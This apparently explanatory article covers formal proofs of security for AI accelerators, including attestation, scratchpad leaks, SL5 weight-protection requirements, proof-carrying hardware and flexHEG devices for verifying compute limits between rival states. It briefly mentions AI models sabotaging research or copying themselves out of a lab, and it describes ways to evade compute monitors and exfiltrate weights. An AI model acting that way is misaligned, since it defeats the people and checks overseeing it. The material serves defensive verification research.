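# Provably secure hardware for AI systems: showing by proof that chips meet security requirements

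## What does it mean to prove that a chip is secure?

Hardware is provably secure if its design comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written security requirement. In AI, this hardware is mostly accelerators, which are chips for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators hold AI models, their users' data and the cryptographic keys that protect both, often in a building that belongs to someone else. The proofs come from formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the chip and a precise statement of what it must or must never do, and a computer checks each step of the argument that the statement follows from the model.

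*Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, 2023) describes formal verification as mainstream in many industrial chip design flows. It adds that most of the tools serve to find ordinary design errors and have severe limitations when used to look for information leaks.

### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying and adding matrices, which are large tables of numbers. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors and 224 processor blocks, each with its own circuits for multiplying matrices. Each block also needs a scratchpad, a small and very fast memory for values that it will soon use again. The scratchpad is typically 16 to 64 kilobytes per block, and the running program is responsible for filling it (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024, *LeftoverLocals*). A large model does not fit there, so most data sit in external memory chips,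 which on Rubin hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 22 terabytes a second. Fast links connect the accelerator to its neighbours, because a large model spreads over many chips. A slower bus connects it to the host, the ordinary computer that sends it work.

An accelerator also contains a few small general-purpose processors that start the chip, allocate its memory and accept commands. They run firmware, low-level software from the chip's maker. NVIDIA publishes little about these processors, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their roles on the older H100 GPU from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. In this reconstruction, a Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signature on the firmware of a second processor, the GPU System Processor, which then manages the chip and agrees on encryption keys with the host's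 driver. Another unit, the Secure Processor, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory that a user has released.

A chip's root of trust is the small block that holds its keys and checks the first code to run. On the H100, the chain of keys begins with a secret that is different in every chip. NVIDIA burns it into fuses during manufacture, and only the Secure Processor can read it. Kunz and colleagues warn that a flaw in the root of trust can affect virtually every application on the system. Hardware is also difficult and sometimes impossible to patch.

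Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, group attackers' goals under the usual security headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality covers users' inputs, which can include medical data, and the model's weights, the learned numbers from which a thief could assemble a working copy. Integrity matters because a small change to the weights or the input can change a network's answers dramatically. An attacker who only stalls the chip harms availability. Keys and firmware are also targets because controlling them makes other attacks possible. Someone who holds a chip's signing key can pass off a fake device as the real one, and someone who replaces the firmware may be able to turn off protections.

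Encryption does not fully protect a model's weights and inputs while the model is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model requires their plain values, since methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not mature enough for work of this size. The weights and inputs are therefore unencrypted inside the accelerator, and the chip's design has to prevent unauthorized access to them.

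### Confidential computing and attestation

The industry's current answer is confidential computing, which means running a workload so that the owner of the machine cannot read or alter it. The hardware isolates a region called the trusted execution environment, even from the operating system. The company that owns the model, the customer who owns the data and the cloud provider that owns the computer can then share one machine without having to trust each other.

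The customer still needs to check that the far end of the connection is a genuine chip in the right state. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. Gu and colleagues trace the procedure on the H100. The customer's program fetches the chip's certificates, confirms that they lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any have been revoked. It then requests a report with 64 records, which hold hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware and settings. The chip signs the report with a key that it derives from its fused secret and from measurements of the firmware. The program compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published values, and a single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

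Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that well-configured confidential computing slows running models by about 1 to 3 per cent and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent. They measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection works. Attestation has a related limit. A valid report establishes which firmware is running on which chip, but not whether the firmware or the circuits contain a flaw, so a genuine chip running approved firmware can still leak data if its design is flawed.

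### From idea to silicon

A chip begins as a description in ordinary language, with diagrams and tables of commands. Engineers turn it into source code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how every stored bit changes at each tick of the clock. Software tools translate the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other tools arrange them into a layout, the geometry that the factory will print. The engineers then send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. After that, changing the circuit requires another production run.

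Most proofs concern the RTL, which Kunz and colleagues call the "golden model", the reference for the final checks before tape-out and the basis of every later refinement. More abstract models are easier to reason about, but they lack the exact timing, and some leaks occur only through timing. Formal methods for the voltages and currents below the RTL are still at an early stage. A proof about RTL therefore covers bits and clock ticks, but not attacks that measure the chip's power use or fire a laser at it. It also doesn't show that the manufactured chip matches the source code.

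### Testing and proof

Engineers normally gain confidence in a design by testing it, but testing every possible input can take too long even for a simple circuit. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A proof gets the same certainty from the structure of the circuit. At each of its 32 positions, a simple adder takes one bit *a* from the first number, one bit *b* from the second and a carry *c* from the position before, and produces a sum bit *s* and a new carry *c′*. The position works correctly if

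*a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c′*

and three input bits allow only eight cases. Eight cases at 32 positions make 256 checks. Now multiply each equation by the value of its position (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and add them all up. Each carry out of one position cancels against the carry into the next, except for the overflow at the very end, and what remains is the statement that the circuit adds correctly, for all 2^64 pairs.

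Software can find this argument automatically. A tool combines the circuit and the specification into one logical formula that is true for exactly the inputs on which they disagree. A program called a SAT solver then searches for such an input. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete bug to examine. If it shows that none exists, the adder is correct, and nobody has had to try the inputs one by one.

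An accelerator is much harder to test than an adder because it has memory. A command's effect can depend on everything that came before it, so a tester has to sample histories as well as inputs. Testing for security is harder still, because an attacker will look for the strange history that nobody thought to try.

Testing still has some advantages. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, point out that tests on finished silicon run at full clock speed and can reveal leaks through physical effects, which a check of the source code may miss. But engineers can observe little of what happens inside the chip during these tests. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the chip, depends heavily on their skill, especially for attacks that nobody has seen before.

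An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how little an outsider can conclude from tests. They read all 4,194,304 addresses in the H100's main window of control registers while confidential computing was on. Nearly all returned zero, as they should if a firewall hides them, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not document these registers, so the researchers could not determine whether any of them leaks sensitive information. Answering that question requires the design itself and a definition of what counts as a leak.

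### Model, specification and threat model

Every proof about a chip is conditional. It shows that the specification holds if the chip behaves like the model and attackers can do no more than the threat model allows. The model is usually the RTL. The specification states precisely what the chip must do or must never do, and the threat model lists what an attacker can see and do. Some authors, including Kunz and colleagues, count the security goal as part of the threat model. If the model, specification or threat model changes, the proof may no longer apply.

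In the 1980s, Britain's Ministry of Defence developed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plant control. Its makers sold it as a verified chip. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who did the proofs, objected to how people were using the word "verified". In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn argued that a proof can show that one written model agrees with another, but cannot establish anything about a physical device, which we can only observe and measure, or about an intention, which exists in the designer's head.

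This problem arose in practice. Cohn's work revealed errors in two of the written models of VIPER that the manufactured chips did not have, apparently because the factory had worked from different documents. Cohn's own first formal version of a circuit diagram had two line names swapped, but it still produced plausible results, and the error was noticed only by chance.

Cohn also wanted people to state the level of a proof every time they cited it. One completed proof about VIPER did not cover what the arithmetic unit computed, so "verified" on that basis meant rather little. Other results assumed that nobody resets the processor in the middle of an instruction. This assumption is reasonable and appears in the formal theorem, but advertisers can easily leave it out. Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the claim that mathematicians had verified VIPER down to its gates and found too little evidence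 to support it.

A security proof's assumptions about the attacker need the same care. In one of the threat models that Kunz and colleagues describe, the attacker can run any program on the processor with an ordinary user's privileges. In another, the attacker can also disturb the circuit anywhere with laser light. Security against each attacker is a separate theorem, so a design may be secure against the first and have no protection against the second. Under NVIDIA's threat model for the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the host's operating system, tamper with traffic on the bus and install other firmware. Opening the chip's package to probe the wires inside is out of scope, and so is shutting the service down.

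The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, and it is often larger than one would like. On the H100, it includes not only the GPU but also the protected virtual machine on the host's CPU, which holds the sensitive data first and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Researchers have found a number of flaws in the CPU technologies that protect such machines, and even a perfect proof about the GPU would not prevent data from leaking through them.

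### A correct chip that leaks

A chip can meet its functional specification and still be insecure. A toy chip shows this. It has one 8-bit scratchpad word, S, and a register, O, that records which of two customers, tenant A or tenant B, currently owns S. Reads and writes come from the current owner, and the control firmware determines when ownership switches.

| Command | Effect on S | Effect on O | Output |
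|---|---|---|---|
| write *v* | S becomes *v* | none | none |
| read | none | none | the value of S |
| switch owner | none | O changes to the other tenant | none |

Suppose the functional specification is that every read returns the most recently written value. The design meets it, since only a write can change S. A tester could try all 256 values under both owners, and all 512 tests would pass. But if A writes 201, the firmware switches owners, and B then reads, B gets 201, which was A's secret.

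The specification requires the leak, because 201 is the most recently written value. If an engineer repairs the chip so that a switch also sets S to zero, B's first read returns 0, which violates the specification. One could weaken the specification to cover only values written since the last switch and allow any result for other reads, but then both the leaky chip and the repaired one would satisfy it. To rule out the leaky chip, the specification also needs to require that nothing B observes depends on what A wrote. This requirement is a simple case of a property called noninterference. In this threat model, B can issue any reads and writes during its own turns but sees only the results of its own reads.

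Real GPUs have had this flaw. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that several models from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear the scratchpad between one user's program and the next. An attacker on the same machine could read the leftover data with fewer than ten lines of GPU code. One AMD card leaked about 181 megabytes per chatbot query, enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answer with high precision. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected. The programming rules for the affected GPUs correspond to the toy chip's weakened specification. They do not guarantee that scratchpad contents survive from one program to the next, and they leave the result of reading uninitialised memory undefined, so a GPU can expose another user's data this way without breaking them.

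AMD's remedy resembles the repair of the toy. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a new operating mode stops processes from running side by side on the GPU and clears registers between them. The weakness is common and appeared for the first time in MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses*, an unranked list of eleven. It can also arise outside the circuits. CIRCL's *CWE-226 Sensitive Information in Resource Not Removed Before Reuse* includes a November 2025 case in Intel's Windows drivers for its AI processors. A proof about those processors' RTL would not have covered the drivers.

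## Who wants proofs about AI chips, and for what purpose?

People want stronger assurance about AI chips mainly to stop thieves from taking models and user data, to control which programs a chip can run, and to let rival companies or states check on each other. Most proposals call for security properties that a proof could establish, but only some call for a proof.

The likely attacker also depends on the purpose. The company that runs the chip is usually a defender against model theft, but it may be the attacker when the aim is to restrict or monitor the chip's work. In that case, the attacker has the chip in its own building for as long as it likes.

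### Protecting models and data from thieves

Discussions of theft often use a scale of five security levels, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

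Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of the scale and aims to stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the first concrete requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public research and have several years and up to $1 billion to spend. They mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, because its models would be an obvious target for rival states. They also consider AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, and the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

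Under the draft standard, the weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a part of the data centre with no outside network connection. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run there. Hardware at the boundary also limits how fast data can leave. The draft sets no figure for this limit, but at 10 kilobytes per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take more than three years to get out.

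The draft also lists features that labs should write into their purchase contracts for accelerators.

| Feature | What the accelerator must do |
|---|---|
| Keys and identity | Store its keys where the host cannot reach them, including an identity key from the factory |
| Memory isolation | Block the host from memory that holds sensitive data, under the accelerator's own control |
| Encrypted links | Encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators |
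| Code checks | Reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature and any other program without a valid signature |
| Attestation | Give remote parties evidence of its identity and state that does not depend on the host |
| Tamper protection | Cover every place where sensitive data are unencrypted, including the circuits that do the arithmetic |

Commercial chips do not yet meet every requirement on the list. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment on the host's CPU, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

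Some of these requirements are close to statements that engineers could prove. For example, the accelerator must cut off the host's access to a region of memory before it decrypts data there, and it must finish encrypting the data before it restores access. Engineers would need to prove that the host can never read a region while it holds unencrypted data. A tester can try the normal sequence and a few interruptions, but a proof would also have to cover a reset between two steps or a second request from the host at the wrong moment.

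Stating what a set of approved programs may do together is harder. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another returns a block of results to the user. Each is harmless in its normal place, but a compromised host could run them one after the other and send the weights out as results. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism against it. The accelerator's firmware could check that tasks run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. Alternatively, the lab could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This avoids waiting for the chip's maker but is more work for the lab.

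The draft relies on tests to decide whether a chip is acceptable. The buyer checks a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read isolated memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft does not require a formal proof of the design. A few checks on a sample offer little protection against a thousand experts with years to look for a flaw.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has the same gap. It recommends a government programme on formal verification for the software of frontier AI systems. For the hardware, it recommends research on tamper resistance, side channels and confidential computing, but doesn't mention proofs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is an exception because its design uses formal methods for the components that need the highest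 assurance.

If a lab did want proof that a chip protects model weights from theft, it could probably get it without the chip's design being made public. The lab and the chip's maker both want the weights to stay secret, so the maker could show the design and the proof to the lab's experts under a confidentiality agreement. A cloud customer is in a harder position because it has to protect its data from the machine's owner. It would need to see the proof or trust someone who has.

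### Chips that run only proven code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful chips should run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a stated set of rules. This is stricter than requiring a signature, which shows who approved a program but not what the program does.

In their scheme, people write the rules as a formal specification, with help from AI. An AI system then writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. Together these form proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s for simpler properties. Secure hardware checks the proof, and the chip runs the program only if every step is valid.

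The scheme works only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be enormous, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, whose checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The AI that writes the program and the proof can therefore be untrustworthy, or even hostile, as long as it doesn't also write the checker.

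Tegmark and Omohundro call a rule that secure hardware enforces in this way a "provable contract", and a device that such a contract governs "provably compliant hardware". A contract can also check a signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. They would apply such contracts first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, and then to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

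A GPU of this kind needs two separate theorems: that the program obeys the rules, and that the chip never starts a program without a valid proof. The second theorem has to cover every way of starting a program, including through debugging ports, firmware updates and the small processors that manage the chip. It also has to show that the program can't change between the check and its execution, since otherwise an attacker could submit a harmless program and then replace it with a harmful one. The first theorem assumes that the chip executes instructions as specified. If the multiplier gives wrong results for some inputs, a program with a valid proof can still break the rules, so the security claim has to include the chip's functional correctness.

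Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require such checks from every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, much as drug regulators require evidence of safety before a sale. The person who wants to break the rules may then be the chip's legal owner, who can open the package and work on it in private. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore list tamper detection as an open research problem. A chip might have sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure, and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its keys when they detect an intrusion. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors catch every physically possible attack. But hardware that can disable itself is also easy for a saboteur to disable.

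Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for proofs starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the assumptions. Computers have a finite number of states, so the two conclude that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

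This argument is a good reason to distrust a design that cannot be proved secure, but it is a weaker reason to distrust one that nobody has proved secure yet, because that design may still be secure. The argument also applies only to the mathematical model, and critics of provable safety doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to rule out every attack.

A more immediate difficulty is that accelerators are used mainly to run neural networks, so a chip that strictly enforced the rule would currently reject most of the work people buy it for. The inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect most programs in their scheme to be ordinary code, which AI would write by extracting what a network has learned. Nobody can yet do this for large models. A contract that checks only signatures or the amount of computation could be in use much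 sooner, though it would guarantee much less.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) places the proposal in a broader family of approaches. Each has a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee applies to the AI together with the software, hardware and other physical components around it. For a chip, the world model would include the circuit, its surroundings and what an attacker can do to them.

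The framework accepts weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure. This is useful for hardware because a physical attack often succeeds only some of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the value of redundancy. If two sensors each miss at most one intrusion in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same intrusion at most one time in a million. But an attacker who finds a way to blind one sensor will try it on the other, and then the failures are no longer independent.

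These ideas could first be tested on something simpler than a full GPU. Tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and small verifiable computing units would be useful on their own, and a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it would be simpler still. Even for the lock, much of the difficulty is in defining the threat model, because a proof that covers ordinary picks might not cover an electronic key that adjusts its own shape.

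### Letting rivals check each other

IFP reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China on AI to prepare ways to verify compliance.

Such an agreement needs a way to check compliance. A state will hesitate to restrict its own AI work if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, but letting foreign inspectors study its models could reveal its secrets. A neutral inspector could solve the problem if all the major powers trusted one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a device instead. It would examine the work inside the data centre and send out only a conclusion, for example that a training run stayed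 below an agreed amount of computation.

They call the system flexHEG. The original concept came from David Dalrymple, also a lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe its main parts:

- The **guarantee processor** is a small general-purpose computer that observes the accelerator and checks whether its work follows the rules.
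- The **secure enclosure** is a physical barrier around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor.
- The **interlock**, which only some versions have, sits on the path by which data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator, so the guarantee processor can see them and, if necessary, stop them.

Before a training run, the developer declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a random session key, encrypts it and sends it to the approved recipients. The interlocks then encrypt everything that leaves an enclosure and decrypt what arrives. Accelerators outside the group cannot read the traffic, so the developer can't secretly add chips to the run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 75 arithmetic operations per byte. For the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with its neighbours, that is roughly 3 per cent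 of the chip's computing capacity.

The guarantee processor must also be able to determine what the accelerator is computing. In one version, the developer declares each operation and the processor recomputes a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about one operation in 192. If a developer falsified 1,000 operations, the chance of all of them escaping the sample would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict the sample and that the processor receives the accelerator's real data.

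At the end, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the run met the rule. The certificate doesn't have to reveal the model, the training data or even the exact amount of computation.

#### Counting the computation behind a model

A limit on training computation shows how such a rule would work and where a proof would help. The interlock has to count operations on its own accelerator and on any others whose results that accelerator uses. A single running total doesn't work because it can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place.

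Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each interlock to keep a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed. When data arrive, they come with the sender's whole log. For each accelerator *k*, the receiver compares its own entry *c*ₖ with the incoming entry *d*ₖ and keeps the larger one:

*c*ₖ becomes max(*c*ₖ, *d*ₖ)

The total is the sum of all the entries. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which is correct. A log with a million entries takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

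A proof would have to show that the total is never lower than the number of operations that could have influenced the data. Long transmissions are easy to overlook. The interlock sends its log first, and the accelerator can keep computing while the rest of the data are sent, so the last part may depend on operations missing from the log. Petrie and Aarne add an allowance for these operations in advance and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it.

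A developer could get around even a perfect counter by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a new run as "training data", which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that outside data should either come with an auditor's confirmation of its origin or be held for several months before use. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 this way. A proof that the interlock counts correctly would not reveal this loophole, because the loophole is in the specification.

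#### Rules, updates and the enclosure

The rules have to change over time, which gives attackers another target. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The basic property is that the processor never installs an update with fewer than *k* valid signatures from different authorised parties. The signatures must come from different parties because otherwise one party could submit its own signature *k* times. If updates are compulsory, the processor can also require a fresh licence every few months and stop the accelerator when the licence expires.

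How strong the enclosure has to be depends on the agreement. If the parties only want to know what happened, and inspectors can visit, it's enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. A binding promise about the future is harder to secure, because the owner might decide to break the enclosure openly and use the chips anyway. The enclosure then has to disable the accelerator before the owner can get past the guarantee processor, for example by applying a sudden high voltage or permanently changing thousands of tiny switches throughout the chip. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

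Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to bind states, but it matters less if the attacker would have to open thousands of enclosures unnoticed.

Under such an agreement, the rival would want proof that the owner can't cheat, and the owner would want proof that the rival can't use the device to spy on it or switch off its data centre. These are separate theorems about the same device, and both sides have to accept both theorems and the specifications. The design has to be open to everyone involved, so a private proof under a confidentiality agreement would be of little use. Each state would also want to check the proofs with its own software.

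Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source. To guard against backdoors, they suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, using reprogrammable chips with a uniform structure, or running the same instructions on processors from three manufacturers and taking a majority vote. These measures deal mostly with backdoors and manufacturing. Formal proof is not among them, but it would complement them by covering design mistakes that all three manufacturers might copy.

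Nobody has built the full system yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open design for the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that a wider effort to produce a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a public research programme to develop the technology in the open.

### On the accelerator or beside it?

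Supporters of these ideas disagree about whether the trusted logic should be part of the accelerator or sit in a separate, much simpler device.

The main reasons to put the guarantee processor on the accelerator are access and physical security. Logic on the same silicon can observe the chip's work directly, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to interfere with its signals. Every chip also leaves the factory with the guarantee processor built in, so nobody can divert part of a shipment before it is installed. Existing NVIDIA GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small processors, and the one that manages the chip has access to its memory controllers. With NVIDIA's help, a firmware update might turn one of these processors into a basic guarantee processor.

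But an accelerator's design is usually a trade secret, and it's a lot to ask one state to trust a huge secret design from another. New hardware also arrives slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

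A separate device could be smaller and slower than an accelerator, and its makers could publish the design without revealing anyone's trade secrets. It could treat the accelerator as a black box, so the same device might work with chips from several companies. A proof about it would also cover far less circuitry. Petrie and Aarne see the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, as the most promising place for outsiders to start. Data centres can already replace it with another manufacturer's card, and many network cards have encryption hardware.

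*A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute*, a 2026 design posted on the forum LessWrong, has a verifier sample traffic from the links between machines. The side under inspection cannot predict which link the verifier will sample, or when. The aim is to collect enough evidence to identify every piece of AI work. One suggestion in the discussion of the design is to begin with inference, the running of finished models, and to rely on later audits of the models until methods for verifying training are ready. The design doesn't require trusting the accelerators. The important claims are that the sampling device copies the traffic faithfully, that nobody can predict what it will sample, and that it leaks nothing to the outside.

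An outside device can monitor only the data that reaches it. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory and 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, but only 128 gigabytes per second over the bus that leads to the wider network. A network card therefore misses most of the traffic. It could try to read the accelerator's memory directly, but a skilled attacker might falsify the data before it arrives. NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocks such reads by other companies' devices, so a feature that protects models from theft hinders inspection.

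The SL5 draft combines both approaches. Separate hardware at the edge of the Weight Enclave enforces a simple limit on outgoing data, and this limit still works if the accelerator has an undiscovered flaw. It protects the weights because they are so large that sending them out would take a long time. A 32-byte cryptographic key would get through in a few milliseconds even at 10 kilobytes per second, so the keys still depend on the security of the accelerator.

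The amount of new hardware needed depends on what the parties want to verify. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, existing hardware would be enough for some international agreements, while others would need large investments in new equipment. On-chip features and separate devices can support each other, since an attacker would have to defeat both. But every added device that can read the accelerator's memory gives a thief another place to steal the weights, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base for the model it inspects.

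## Which security properties can be stated and proved?

Nobody can prove that an accelerator "protects the weights" until someone states that requirement as a formula. A correct proof of the wrong kind of formula can leave the weights exposed, and the right kind depends on the requirement. An access rule describes one run of the chip at a time, a ban on leaks requires comparing two runs, and some defences against physical measurement need statements about probability.

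### Rules about a single run

A run is the sequence of states that a chip passes through, one per clock tick, as it responds to its inputs. The simplest security properties are invariants, which are true in every state the chip can reach. In these examples, *t* is any clock tick and the arrow means "implies".

| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | reads(*X*, *a*, *t*) → owner(*a*, *t*) = *X* | Tenant *X* can read address *a* only while *X* owns it |
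| Debug lock | booted(*t*) → locked(*t*) | Once the chip has booted, its debug port is locked |
| Key access | reads(*c*, key, *t*) → *c* = crypto engine | Only the encryption circuit can read the key |

Two checks are enough to prove an invariant. The first confirms that the invariant is true after setup. The second starts from an arbitrary state in which it is true, lets the system take one step, and confirms that it is still true. Together they cover runs of any length. *Sockeye* (2025), which describes a tool for checking hardware against its reference manuals, gives this pattern in code.

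Other single-run rules concern the order of events. For example, the draft SL5 standard requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access to memory before decrypting data there.

An access rule also needs a way to identify who is making a request. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, examined the module that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. Each request has 50 bits: 16 for an address, 32 for data and two for the type of request. None of them identifies the sender. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 to the units they addressed. The other went to an unused address. For this module alone, an engineer cannot state the rule that only privileged software may configure the accelerator without adding a field for the sender or assuming that another circuit has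 already blocked unauthorised requests. Hasan and colleagues note that whether the gap is exploitable depends on the rest of the chip.

The toy chip with one scratchpad word, S, and an ownership register, O, has a more instructive problem. Its natural access rule is

reads(*X*, S, *t*) → O(*t*) = *X*

The leaky design obeys this rule in every run, because only the current owner can issue reads. When tenant B reads the 201 that tenant A left in S, O is already set to B, so the rule allows the read. The rule controls who can use S, but A's secret is the value in S, which stays there when the owner changes.

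### Comparing two runs

Forbidding B to read any value that A wrote would not fix the rule, because a rule about single runs can't distinguish a leak from a coincidence. Suppose a different chip always returns 201 to B, whatever A does. It can produce the same run as the toy chip, in which A writes 201, the firmware switches, and B reads 201. Only the toy chip reveals A's secret in this run, but the rule must allow the run on both chips or forbid it on both.

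Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, solved this by comparing runs. They called their property noninterference: what one group of users does has no effect on what another user sees. If *w* is any sequence of commands, A does not interfere with B when

what B sees after *w* = what B sees after *w* without A's commands

Suppose that on the toy chip, S starts at 0 and *w* is "A writes 201, switch, B reads". B sees 201. Removing A's command leaves "switch, B reads", and B sees 0. The results differ, so the chip fails. On the repaired chip, every switch sets S to 0, so B sees 0 in both cases. The results also match for every other sequence, because S is 0 at the start of each of B's turns and only B can change it during the turn.

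Hardware engineers more often keep A's commands and change only the secret values in them. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula for this version, observational determinism. In simplified notation, with *l* for the public input and *o* for what the attacker observes, it is

for all runs *π* and *π′*: if *l*(*π*) = *l*(*π′*), then *o*(*π*) = *o*(*π′*) at every tick

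In the toy example, the public input is B's commands and the switches, and the observation is the result of B's reads. This version of the property hides what A wrote, but not necessarily the fact that A was active. Deleting A's commands tests whether both are hidden.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave such properties their general name. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if each of its runs belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of runs, so whether a system has the property depends on all of its runs taken together. Every definition of secure information flow they investigated was a hyperproperty, not a trace property.

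A strict rule about single runs can still be enough to imply noninterference for a particular design. In the repaired toy, "S is 0 whenever B's turn begins" is such a rule. *VeriCHERI* (2024) uses a similar shortcut for processors with CHERI, a technology for isolating regions of memory. It derives properties of one run over a few clock ticks from security goals that compare two runs of unlimited length, which makes the proofs much easier to scale.

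Stating a noninterference property for a real chip requires specifying four things, which *SLED-IFV* (2026) lists as the design, the protected source, the public observation and the assumptions about the environment. The assumptions deserve suspicion because they may not hold in practice. For example, the toy's specification assumes that ownership switches at the same ticks in both runs. If the firmware instead hands over S as soon as A finishes, and A's running time depends on its data, B can learn something from when the switch happens. The proof would still be valid, but it would not cover this leak.

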